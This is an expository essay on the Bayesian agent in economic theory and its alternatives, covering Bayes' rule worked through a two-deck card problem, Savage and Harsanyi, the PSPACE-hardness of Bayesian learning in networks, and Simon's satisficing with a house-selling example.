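# Bounded rationality and behavioural learning rules as alternatives to the Bayesian agent in economic theory

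## The Bayesian agent and its place in economics

In economic theory, the standard model of a person who must act without knowing all the facts is the Bayesian agent. This agent assigns a probability to every possibility that matters, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in, and then takes the action with the best results on average. *Bounded Rationality, Beliefs, and Behavior* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) recounts that Herbert Simon proposed the term *bounded rationality* in the 1950s for the ways in which real decision-making falls short of what traditional economic models assume. Since then, economists and psychologists have tried simpler rules, such as searching until something is good enough, repeating what has worked, averaging the opinions of one's neighbours, or reacting to evidence in a consistent but incorrect way. Judging any of these rules requires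 a fairly exact idea of the Bayesian agent it replaces.

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of how the Bayesian agent reached economics, defines the agent as one that assigns probabilities to whatever is unknown, updates them by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected utility. A *state* is a full description of the facts that bear on the decision. The *prior* is the agent's probability for a state before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood* of the evidence under a state is the probability of seeing that evidence if the state were true.

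### Bayes' rule and two decks of cards

With two states, A and B, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

or, for evidence S,

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = [P(S | A) / P(S | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. Odds of 4 to 1 on A mean that A has a probability of 4/5.

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin 2018), a long survey of the experimental evidence, gives this version of a problem from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. There are two very large decks of cards. In deck A, two-thirds of the cards are marked a and one-third are marked b; in deck B, the proportions are reversed. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a deck, draws twelve cards from it, and gets eight a's and four b's. How probable is it that the deck is A?

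The coin makes the prior odds 1 to 1. A card marked a is twice as probable under deck A as under deck B (2/3 against 1/3), so each a doubles the odds on A and each b halves them. Eight a's and four b's therefore multiply the odds by 2⁸/2⁴ = 16, which gives posterior odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 (about 94%). Calculating the probability of the whole sample gives the same ratio, since deck A produces eight a's in twelve draws about 23.8% of the time and deck B about 1.5% of the time.

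Each b cancels one a, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Two a's in two draws and 51 a's in 100 draws both give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Most people find this hard to accept, because two out of two looks much more lopsided. The proportion of a's is a poor guide to the odds. Four a's and two b's also give 80%, but forty a's and twenty b's, in the same proportion, give odds of more than a million to one.

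The cancelling is exact only because the decks are mirror images. If deck B were half a's and half b's, an a would multiply the odds on A by 4/3 and a b would multiply them by 2/3. The same twelve cards would then leave the odds on A at only about 2 to 1.

Beliefs matter to economists because people act on them. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the action's outcome in that state. Suppose a bet pays $10 if the deck is A and costs $100 if it is B, and that utility equals the dollar amount for sums this small. Before the draws the bet is worth half of $10 minus half of $100, a loss of $45. After the draws it is worth 16/17 of $10 minus 1/17 of $100, a gain of about $3.50, so the Bayesian agent accepts. A person who put the chance of deck A at 70%, as the median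 subject in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment did, would expect to lose $23 and would refuse.

### Averaging and order-independence

Two properties of Bayes' rule carry much of the weight in economic theory.

One property of Bayesian updating, which statisticians call the martingale property, is that the agent's expected posterior equals the prior. Suppose an agent has seen a single a and so assigns deck A a probability of 2/3. The chance that the next card is an a is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. An a would raise the probability of deck A to 4/5, and a b would lower it to 1/2. The average, 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2, is 2/3, the same as before the draw. A Bayesian agent can therefore expect to learn something from the next card, but cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average, because an agent who expected that should already have changed its belief.

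The other property is that the order and grouping of the evidence do not affect the result. Suppose the first six cards were all a's, giving odds of 64 to 1, and the last six were two a's and four b's, which cut the odds by a factor of four. The odds are again 16 to 1, as they would be if the same twelve cards were seen in any other order or all at once. The agent can therefore store the current probability and discard the evidence that produced it.

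Many rules have one of these properties, but Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, proved that only Bayes' rule has both, given a few mild conditions: uninformative evidence doesn't change beliefs, the labels on the evidence don't matter, beliefs respond continuously, and strong enough evidence can move them anywhere. His proof relies on a description of every rule that gives the same result however the evidence is grouped. Each such rule transforms the belief by some fixed function, applies Bayes' rule to the transformed belief, and then reverses the transformation. If the rule also has the averaging property, the function must leave beliefs unchanged.

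One rule that fails is conservative updating, in which the agent moves only part of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian posterior. If the agent moves half way, one card changes the probability of deck A from 50% to either 58.3% or 41.7%, with equal chances, so the averaging property holds. But two a's raise the probability to 65% if the agent sees them together and to 66% if the agent sees them one at a time. Cripps gives the example of two people at a bus stop. One has been waiting and updating every minute, and the other has just arrived and hears how long no bus has come. They end up with different beliefs about the service, even if they began with the same beliefs and now know the same facts. A theorist who uses such a rule therefore also needs a theory of when people update.

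### Savage's theorem and the common prior

In the card problem, the coin supplies the prior. Most decisions don't come with given probabilities, but Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive them from a person's choices. He described a decision by states, outcomes, and acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every state. For example, carrying an umbrella means staying dry if it rains and carrying it unnecessarily if it doesn't. Suppose a person can rank all conceivable acts, and the ranking obeys certain axioms of consistency. The central axiom, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. Savage proved that such a person has a utility function and a single probability distribution over states, and prefers one act to another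 exactly when its expected utility is higher. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) credit him with the first complete derivation of Bayesian expected utility from preferences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that he combined the subjective probability of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti with the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms require only consistency, so a person can satisfy them all and still hold very inaccurate probabilities, and two such people can disagree completely. Savage also meant the theory as a standard for how people ought to choose, a claim that Shafer disputed in *Savage Revisited* (1986).

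Savage's theory dealt with one person at a time, but John Harsanyi, an economist working on game theory, needed one for several people. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considered two competitors setting prices, neither of whom knows the other's costs. The first competitor's best price depends on what she believes about her rival's costs, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he thinks she believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by treating the situation as if a lottery had first drawn every player's costs, finances and information from one probability distribution known to all, called the common prior. Each player sees only his or her own draw and works out by conditional probability what it implies about the rest. Under a common prior, people who disagree must have seen different things,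 a view that *Fundamental Agreement* calls the Harsanyi doctrine. If Ann sees one a card and Bob sees one b, she puts deck A at 2/3 and he puts it at 1/3, and the cards account for the whole gap. If Bob had simply started at 1/3, Savage's axioms would allow this, but the common prior would rule it out. In Part III of the series (1968), Harsanyi recommended assuming a common prior unless there were special reasons not to, and extended the theory to games without one. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let tastes be personal but not probabilities, when Savage had derived both separately for each individual. Part of the assumption's appeal is that it lets economists prove results such as Robert Aumann's theorem that agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree.

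### How the agent became standard

Savage was writing for statisticians, not economists. According to Giocoli, he wanted to teach statisticians to act like rational decision-makers and then to rebuild their established methods on that basis. He attempted the rebuilding in the second part of his 1954 book, but it failed. He could find no use in his scheme for interval estimation, one of statisticians' main tools, and later admitted that the justification he had promised could not be given. Other decision rules with respectable axioms were available by 1957, when Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa surveyed them in *Games and Decisions*. Giocoli therefore regards the success of Savage's theory in economics as a puzzle.

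Giocoli offers two conjectures about why economists adopted the Bayesian agent. One is that they already understood rationality as consistency among choices, and Savage showed how to hold beliefs to the same standard. The other is that the idea spread through business schools. At Harvard, Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer taught future managers to put a probability on an informed hunch and revise it as data came in, and in 1960–61 Raiffa ran an eleven-month programme, funded by the Ford Foundation, for forty professors from management schools. This is plausible, but so far the evidence is mostly that the same people were in the same places, and Giocoli himself says that someone would have to go through the old reading lists. It is clearer what happened later, when Harsanyi and others made Savage's theory the basis of game theory, and the Bayesian agent spread with the game theory boom of the late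 1970s and early 1980s.

Psychologists had been testing Bayes' rule on people for much of this time. Ward Edwards wrote a 1963 paper with Savage and Harold Lindman that introduced psychologists to Bayesian statistics. He and his student Larry Phillips later ran experiments in which people watched poker chips come out of a bag and stated their probabilities. Benjamin dates most experiments of this type to 1964–1973, so Harsanyi's papers appeared in the middle of that period. The most common finding was that people revised their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. Kahneman and Tversky began publishing on errors of judgement in 1971 and soon drew the field towards more lifelike problems.

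Very little of this reached economists. David Grether used the psychologists' method in 1980 to run the first economics experiment on belief updating, but his paper did not mention their earlier experiments. He told Benjamin he recalled a referee asking him to remove the references. Schweighofer-Kodritsch counts 53 citations of Grether's paper in its first ten years and 63 in 2022 alone. Even behavioural economists, who wanted to bring more psychology into economics, started with attitudes to risk, fairness and delay, and still assumed that people's beliefs were Bayesian. Benjamin suspects this was partly because few of the datasets available to economists recorded beliefs.

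### Where a theorist can depart from it

A theorist who finds the Bayesian agent implausible can model an agent that does not optimise. Such an agent might accept the first bet that seems good enough or keep taking whichever bet paid last time, and neither rule requires a prior.

A modeller can also keep the agent's opinions and change the updating rule. Suppose an agent multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each a card and divides them by 1.5 for each b card, when the correct factor is 2. After eight a's and four b's, the agent's odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. A more drastic change is to have agents ignore the cards and adopt the average of their neighbours' opinions.

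Alternatively, the theorist can keep Bayes' rule but restrict what the agent observes or which explanations the agent considers. For example, an agent might update correctly but wrongly believe that a's make up 60% of deck A and 40% of deck B. An a card then multiplies the odds on deck A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the answer is again 84%.

Nobody could tell the agent with the wrong rule from the agent with the wrong model by their answers alone. Noor and Yang (2026) study this overlap in general, asking when apparently non-Bayesian behaviour could come from a Bayesian agent who overestimates or underestimates how reliable the evidence is. In the card problem, telling both agents the true proportions separates them, because the one with the wrong model moves to 94% while the other stays at 84%. Grether chose bags and chips partly because a visible random process leaves people less room to fill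 in details of their own.

Ortoleva (2024), in *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating*, sorts the models more finely, by cause, separating mistakes from doubts about one's own prior, sensible ways of saving attention or memory, and the wish to hold pleasant beliefs. A theorist can also combine departures from Bayesian assumptions, which does not always make the agent perform worse. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some non-Bayesian rules outperform Bayes' rule when the agent's model of the world is wrong.

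## What Bayesian reasoning demands of the agent and of the theorist

In the problem with two decks of cards, the agent has two states to consider, a coin supplies the prior, and updating takes one multiplication. Most situations that economists model are harder in three ways. The agent has to list every state that matters and assign each one a prior probability. It has to compute a posterior from what it observes, which may take far more than one multiplication. And the theorist has to work out what all the agents in a model will do. It helps to distinguish the agent's difficulties from the theorist's, because economists often justify a simpler model by pointing to the agent's difficulties when their own were at least as pressing.

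### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage limited his theory to what he called small worlds. He explained the idea with two proverbs, quoted by Binmore (2007) in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*: in a small world a person can always look before she leaps, but in a large world she sometimes has to cross a bridge when she comes to it. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

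Savage's axioms require consistency but don't supply the probabilities, and he explained only informally how a person arrives at them. She starts from gut feelings, asks what she would believe after each piece of evidence she might receive, and revises her answers until they all fit a single prior. Luce and Raiffa called this "jockeying". Savage did it himself when the French economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a set of lottery questions violated the axioms, and he changed his answers. The person therefore arrives at her prior only after considering every posterior she might need. If she could receive twenty yes-or-no reports, she would have to consider about a million combinations of evidence.

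In a large world she can't even list the reports. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody blames for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. When something like that turns up, a sensible person thinks again, and may end up reversing an old opinion. Bayes' rule has no room for this. If E and F are both among the possibilities B that the news leaves open, then

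P(E | B) / P(F | B) = P(E) / P(F),

so news that only rules out other possibilities can never change which of the two is likelier. That is reasonable for someone who examined everything beforehand. Someone who skipped the unlikely branches to save effort would be foolish not to go back to them once one of them came true.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. A Bayesian can reply that people have to act anyway, and that if their actions are consistent they will look as though they had a prior. But for Gilboa and colleagues, rationality also involves being able to justify a belief, and people sometimes have to trade consistency against justification. In *Rationality of belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite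 and Schmeidler (2012) add that economists' usual standard, a prior over a "Grand State Space" covering every source of uncertainty, is too weak because it doesn't separate rational beliefs from irrational ones, and too strong because it requires a prior from people who often lack the information to form one.

They find Savage's axioms more convincing when the states are naturally given, as with a deck of cards, than when an analyst has constructed them. For example, suppose a doctor has three drugs, each of which may or may not cure a patient. An analyst can define a state as a list of which drugs would work, which gives 2³ = 8 states. An act can either cure the patient or not in each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 conceivable acts. Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all of them, although the doctor can choose only three and most of the others are not things anyone could do. With ten drugs,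 the number of acts has more than 300 digits.

These arguments do less damage to economics than their tone suggests. Binmore does not object to statisticians using priors that have worked well in similar cases, and he exempts game theory because a game is a small world almost by definition. The arguments do weaken the claim that every rational person must be a Bayesian agent. They also weaken the case for the common prior, since it is hard to see why two people should choose the same prior if the available information does not single one out.

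### Computing a posterior in a network

A theorist can assume the states and the prior, but the agent still has to do the updating. The best evidence on how hard this can be comes from *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), which analyses a model of people exchanging opinions in a network.

A group of people want to know whether some statement is true, for instance that a share price will rise. Each starts with a prior of 1/2 and receives one private signal, 1 or 0, where a 1 favours "true". The signals are independent given the truth, but some may be stronger than others. At times 0, 1, 2 and so on, everyone simultaneously announces whether they think the statement is more likely true or false, and each person hears only the announcements of their neighbours in a network. Everyone is honest and updates by Bayes' rule. The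 shape of the network, the strength of each person's signal and everyone's rationality are common knowledge.

The first two rounds are easy. At time 0 people have only their own signals, so each announcement reveals the speaker's signal. At time 1 a person multiplies the likelihood ratio of her own signal by those of her neighbours' signals. Taking logarithms turns this into addition. If ℓ stands for the logarithm of a signal's likelihood ratio, she announces "true" exactly when

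ℓ(own signal) + sum of ℓ(neighbours' signals) > 0.

From time 2 onwards, the announcements an agent hears depend on people she may not be able to hear, and several of them may depend on the same person. Suppose Ann's neighbours are Bob and Carol. All three have signals that multiply or divide the odds by 2, and all three received a 0. At time 0 Bob and Carol announce "false", so at time 1 Ann's odds on "true" are 1 to 8. At time 1 Bob and Carol both switch to "true". Ann knows that each of them listens to one other person, whose signal multiplies or divides the odds by 4, and that only a 1 from that person could have changed their minds. She hears the same announcements whether Bob and Carol listen to two different people or both listen to Dave, but her odds should differ. If they listen to different people, she has learned of two strong signals, and her odds become 16/8, or 2 to 1 on "true".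 If they both listen to Dave, she has learned of only one, and her odds become 4/8, or 2 to 1 on "false".

Ann could work out Dave's signal, but an announcement usually reveals much less. If Bob had no signal of his own and listened to nine people with equally strong signals, his "true" at time 1 would show only that at least five of the nine received a 1, which leaves 256 of the 512 possible patterns. Carol might also listen to nine people, four of whom Bob listens to as well.

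One method that always works is what Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard*, call iterated elimination of infeasible signals. Ann lists every possible pattern of signals for the whole group. For each pattern, she works out what her neighbours would have announced, crosses out the pattern if it contradicts what she heard, and then adds up the probabilities of the remaining patterns under each state. To know what Bob would have announced, she also has to track which patterns he would have crossed out by then, and likewise for everyone who influences him. Thirty people with binary signals allow about a billion patterns, and each additional person doubles the number. Because the method compares patterns with other patterns, the bound on its running time grows as 2²ⁿ⁻¹ for n people, times some smaller factors. For thirty people, that term is about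 6 × 10¹⁷.

A slow method for a problem doesn't prove that there is no fast one, so computer scientists use complexity classes to compare how hard problems are. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as with a completed crossword. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. PSPACE, which includes NP, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

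Hązła and colleagues prove that computing an agent's announcement is NP-hard at time 2, the first round after the easy ones, and PSPACE-hard when the time can be any number. Approximating the posterior is just as hard, because in their networks it is extremely close to either 0 or 1, and even a rough approximation would have to determine which. The difficulty is therefore not confined to posteriors near 1/2, where a small error changes the announcement. Hązła and colleagues had also shown in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard when people announce their exact probabilities.

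All of this assumes that P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still described the question as open on December 3, 2026, a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that two related algebraic classes, VP and VNP, differ. The PSPACE result needs only the weaker assumption that P and PSPACE differ.

### From a logical formula to a network

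The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network so that one person's correct announcement gives the answer to the puzzle. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₃ or not x₅" can take values that make every clause true. It is one of the standard NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems in NP.

Each variable x gets two agents, one for x and one for not-x, whose private signals stand for truth values. An observer, whose announcement will be the hard one to compute, learns about these agents only through small groups of helpers, which Hązła and colleagues call gadgets. She learns from a variable's gadget only that exactly one of the variable's two agents received a 1. She learns from a clause's gadget only that at least one of four agents received a 1: the three agents for the clause's terms and an extra agent E, who belongs to every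 clause. The helpers' own signals would shift the observer's belief, so the gadgets contain further agents whose signals cancel the shift.

Two kinds of pattern fit what the observer has heard. In the first, E received a 1, which satisfies every clause gadget, so the x's can have any values. In the second, E received a 0 and the x's must make the whole formula true, so such patterns exist only if the formula can be satisfied.

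Two more agents receive very strong signals, which the observer can link to E's, and these signals give the patterns different weights. Apart from constant factors, every pattern has probability 0.6ᵇ if the state is "false", where b sets the strength of the extra signals. If the state is "true", a pattern has probability 0.4ᵇ when E received a 1 and 0.9ᵇ when E received a 0. With 20 variables there are about a million ways to assign values to the x's. If b is 100 and just one of them solves the puzzle, that one outweighs all the rest, and the observer's odds on "true" are more than 30 billion to 1. If there is no solution, her odds on "false" are higher still. Anyone who could quickly compute her announcement could therefore quickly decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

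The proof of the PSPACE result replaces the puzzle with a game in which two players take turns setting groups of variables, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. The network contains a series of observers, each facing a problem with one more turn than the previous observer's. In a game with K turns, the hard announcement comes at time 2K.

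Real friendship networks are not arranged like this, and Hązła and colleagues state that their results concern the worst case. In their 2017 proof, the signal patterns that make the problem hard have exponentially small probability even within the specially built network. Whether typical cases are hard is an open question.

Some realistic cases are easy. Suppose that whenever Ann hears Bob, she hears everyone Bob hears, as in a committee whose members all sit in one room. She then knows what lay behind each of Bob's announcements and can keep a separate list of possible signals for each person, instead of a list of patterns for the whole group. The work also stays manageable if only a fixed number of people can influence anyone, directly or indirectly, however large the network grows. Hązła and colleagues cite earlier work on people who receive signals with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution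 and announce their full beliefs. The computation then takes polynomial time, because every announced estimate is a weighted sum of the original signals and the agent only has to track the weights.

Hązła and colleagues also write that a model is implausible if its agents must carry out computations that would take prohibitively long. This is a fair objection to assuming Bayesian agents in every network, but it has little force for a jury or a small committee.

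### The theorist's difficulty

Theorists gave up Bayesian agents in networks long before anyone proved these results, partly for their own convenience. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal ruled out fully Bayesian agents in their influential 1998 model of learning from neighbours "to keep the model mathematically tractable" (quoted in Mossel, Sly and Tamuz 2018, *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*). Their agents update correctly on their own and their neighbours' results, but draw no conclusions from what the neighbours choose. A farmer of this kind would learn from a neighbour's harvest, but would not wonder what the neighbour had seen elsewhere that made her change crops. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz 2017) gives two reasons for bounded rationality: Bayesian calculations quickly become intractable for the agents, and simpler agents make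 the analysis easier. Many other theorists have replaced the Bayesian agent with one that averages its neighbours' opinions.

Theorists who keep Bayes' rule simplify something else. In *The Social Learning Barrier*, Brandl (2025) explains that rational agents who interact repeatedly are hard to study because an agent may take a worse action today to get others to reveal more tomorrow, and the others may anticipate this. One remedy is to let each agent act only once. In the herding models of the early 1990s, people choose one after another, each seeing a private signal and all the earlier choices. In the two-deck example, if the first two people draw *a* cards and choose deck A, a third who draws a *b* still has odds of 2 to 1 on A and chooses it too. Everyone after that does the same whatever they draw, so later choices reveal nothing. The model is easy to solve because no agent has to interpret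 a reaction to its own behaviour.

The other remedy is to make agents myopic, so that they act repeatedly but care only about the current round. This helps the theorist much more than the agent. The agents in Hązła and colleagues' network are myopic, but their updating is still PSPACE-hard.

A problem that is too hard for the agent to solve may still be manageable for the theorist. Mossel and colleagues proved, without computing anyone's posterior, that Bayesian agents in large networks where listening is mutual almost certainly all end up with the right answer, provided that the strength of their initial beliefs varies continuously. Roughly, people in distant parts of a large network reach their conclusions almost independently, so it is very unlikely that all of them settle on the same wrong one. The result depends on mutual listening. If everybody watches a "royal family" of five who hear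 almost nothing from the public, the five may all start out wrong and mislead everyone else, however large the network is.

A learning rule can also be easy for the agent to apply but hard for the theorist to analyse. Frongillo and colleagues describe agents who each receive one measurement of an unknown number and then, every round, take the best weighted average of the estimates they heard in the previous round. The calculation is routine for an agent who knows how the estimates are correlated, but when they wrote, nobody knew whether the estimates in such a group always converge.

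Sometimes a theorist's simplifying assumption about how rational agents are turns out not to matter. One example is learning in groups where people receive new signals every round and also see what their neighbours do. In 2021 Harel, Mossel, Strack and Tamuz showed that, for myopic Bayesian agents who all observe one another, the speed of learning stays bounded however large the group is. Huang, Strack and Tamuz extended the result in 2024 to agents who care about the future and to a wide range of networks. Brandl then proved that the slowest learner's speed has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the size of the group, whatever strategies the agents use, Bayesian or not. To make few mistakes, people must follow the others even when their own signals disagree, but once they do that, their actions stop conveying what they know.

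### Behaving as if

Many economists would say that none of this matters, because a model doesn't have to describe how people think. Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) gives the classic defence of this view. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. Nobody believes that he does this, but Friedman was confident in the hypothesis because he thought that players who were not "capable of reaching essentially the same result" would not be experts. The analogy has irritated people ever since, including a writer at Evonomics who recalls being "dumbfounded" by it in 1967. It is still a good argument about billiards, which raises the question of why it works there.

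A trained eye and arm can approximate the solution to a billiard shot, which a computer can feasibly calculate. But if people in every possible network always announced what Bayesian agents would announce, and did so within a reasonable time, a computer scientist could use them to solve any 3-SAT puzzle. She could turn the puzzle into a network, put a person in the observer's place, let that person hear the required announcements, and read off the solution from the reply. This would work whether the person calculated, guessed by instinct or followed a habit. Instinct and habit are also procedures, and they are subject to the same limits as computers unless brains can quickly do things that computers can't. The "as if" argument therefore can't justify assuming that people behave like Bayesian agents in all networks.

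It can still hold in a narrower range of cases. People may face only easy problems, such as those of a committee in one room. A simple rule may also give the Bayesian answer, as weighted averaging does with Gaussian signals if the weights are right. And since the hard patterns in the 2017 proof are so rare, an agent who got all of them wrong might match the Bayesian agent almost all the time, so a theorist predicting average behaviour could reasonably ignore them. But this has to be shown for the particular model, and the average-case results needed to show it are mostly missing.

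Billiard players also see at once whether each shot went in, play similar shots thousands of times, and don't become experts if they keep missing. Someone forming an opinion about a political party's policies may never find out whether she was right. Friedman could also assume that expert players make their shots, but it is in doubt whether people succeed in forming the beliefs a Bayesian would. Even in the card problem, which needs only one multiplication, the median answer was far from the Bayesian one.

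In a large world, it isn't clear what would count as success, whereas any spectator can judge whether the billiard player sinks the ball he is aiming to sink. If nothing settles which prior is right, saying that someone acts as if she were a Bayesian agent means only that her choices are consistent with some prior, however absurd.

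## Simon's alternative: search until an option is good enough

Herbert Simon avoided these difficulties by asking less of the agent. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people carry out the standard calculations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they look through their options and take the first that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. An agent who does this doesn't have to compare every option with every other. The phrase "bounded rationality" doesn't appear in the 1955 paper, and Simon first used it in 1957 (Giarlotta and Petralia, *Simon's bounded rationality*, 2024).

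### The two-step search

Simon kept the usual set of actions, the outcomes each action might lead to, and a pay-off for each outcome. He simplified the decision by having the agent consider only some of the available actions and by making each pay-off either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory). The boundary between the two is the aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory.

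The agent first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. If S′ is the satisfactory set and Sₐ contains everything that action a might lead to, the requirement is

Sₐ ⊆ S′.

At the start the agent may know little about what an action leads to, so Sₐ is large. Gathering information shrinks it. The agent only has to investigate actions whose Sₐ might end up inside S′, and can stop as soon as one does.

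This procedure uses no probabilities, so it requires little computation, but it makes the agent extremely cautious. An agent who aspires not to lose money would refuse the earlier bet on deck A however many *a*'s came out, because deck B never becomes impossible. The Bayesian agent accepted that bet after twelve cards. Evidence changes the choices of Simon's agent only by ruling outcomes out, so anyone who follows the rule and still takes ordinary risks must be leaving remote outcomes off the list. The model doesn't explain how people decide which ones to leave off.

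Simon thought that chess players choose moves roughly as follows. At move 20, White has a rough idea of which moves could lead to a clearly won position by move 30. She picks one, explores Black's replies, and drops the move if a reply spoils it. With roughly 32 legal moves at every turn, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ continuations. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions and found that he could limit his search to fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions are a very small sample, and he did not report how good the resulting moves were. Fewer than 100 seems realistic, though. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon cited research begun by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which expert players seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving.

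People often have several goals that they can't measure on one scale. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. In a standard economic model, she would have to know how much extra salary makes up for a worse climate. Simon's agent instead sets an aspiration level k for each goal and accepts a job if what it offers, V, is high enough on all of them:

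V₁ ≥ k₁, V₂ ≥ k₂, …, Vₙ ≥ kₙ.

A committee can use the same test, with one V for each member. The drawback is that a very good result on one goal can't make up for a slight shortfall on another. For example, a job that pays three times the hoped-for salary fails the test if the town is a little too cold.

Nothing so far guarantees that any option will pass, or that only one will. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, which he admitted was a "vague principle". An agent can also respond to failure by considering more options. Simon gave some students and friends a problem in which one choice would bring either a large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't work out. They were very reluctant to stick to the choices he gave them, and tried to invent safer ones.

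### Selling a house

The aspiration level can itself be calculated, and Simon used the house sale to show what the calculation requires. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price and sells if an offer exceeds it. Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the amount she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets the best prices afterwards.

Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, and every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely. The seller can't go back to an offer she has refused, and she must take whatever comes on the third day. She can then work backwards. The third offer will be $15,000 on average, so on day two she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers are above that, and they average $17,500. If she reaches day two with the house unsold, she can therefore expect

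½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250,

which is her acceptance price for day one. She has a 37.5% chance of selling on day one, for $18,125 on average, so at the outset she can expect

0.375 × $18,125 + 0.625 × $16,250 ≈ $16,953.

A satisficer picks an acceptance price without doing any of this. The table compares several sellers who face the same offers.

| Seller | Acceptance price, day 1 | Acceptance price, day 2 | Expected sale price |
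|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first offer | none | – | $15,000 |
| Optimal | $16,250 | $15,000 | $16,953 |
| Satisficer, fixed at $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,920 |
| Satisficer, fixed at $19,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 | $15,855 |
| Satisficer who starts high and gives way | $19,000 | $15,000 | $16,575 |
| "Optimal" seller who believes offers run from $14,000 to $24,000 | $20,250 | $19,000 | $15,450 |

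Satisficing with a sensible aspiration costs the seller about $33, while a badly chosen aspiration costs her about $1,100 and leaves her only $855 better off than if she had taken the first offer.

The satisficer only has to compare an offer with a number. To find her prices, the optimal seller needs to know how likely each offer is on every later day and when she will have to sell. If she is wrong about the range of offers, her calculation can do more harm than good, as the last row shows. A Bayesian agent who was unsure of the range could learn from the first offer, but she would need a prior over possible ranges and a much longer calculation.

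But a seller who chooses $16,000 instead of $19,000 probably knows something about the market, so her aspiration includes some of the knowledge that the rule seems to do without. Simon expected a seller without that knowledge to start high, watch the offers, and adjust. In the example, a seller who starts at $19,000 and drops to $15,000 recovers about two-thirds of what she would lose by holding out, partly because $15,000 happens to be the best price for day two.

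How well a rough rule works therefore depends on the situation as well as on the agent. Simon's sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), illustrates this with a simple organism that needs only food. It wanders at random, sees a short distance ahead, and heads straight for any food it sees. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, and each step brings 1,000 new places into view. The chance of seeing no food in 100 steps is then about 1 in 22,000. If the organism can go that long without eating, it would gain almost nothing by planning its route. If food were a hundred times scarcer, an organism following the same rule would see none in 100 steps about 90% of the time, and would usually starve.

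### Satisficing and optimal search

Many economists would accept this account but still deny that satisficing is an alternative to optimisation. In George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961), buyers collect price quotes only as long as the expected saving from another quote is worth its cost. Later search models gave the agent a reservation level, the lowest value at which it stops searching. In these models, stopping at a good enough option is optimal because the cost of searching further exceeds the expected gain.

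Suppose the house seller has no deadline, but each new offer costs her an amount c in time and trouble. If she already has an offer of R (in thousands of dollars), the next one will beat it with probability (20 − R)/10, and by (20 − R)/2 on average. Her best reservation level is where the expected gain equals the cost:

(20 − R)² / 20 = c.

The seller's optimal minimum price is $16,000 if each offer costs her $800 to obtain, and $19,000 if each costs $50. Every minimum between $10,000 and $20,000 is optimal for some cost. An economist who sees only that a seller held out for $16,000 can therefore always say that she was optimising and that another offer would have cost her $800.

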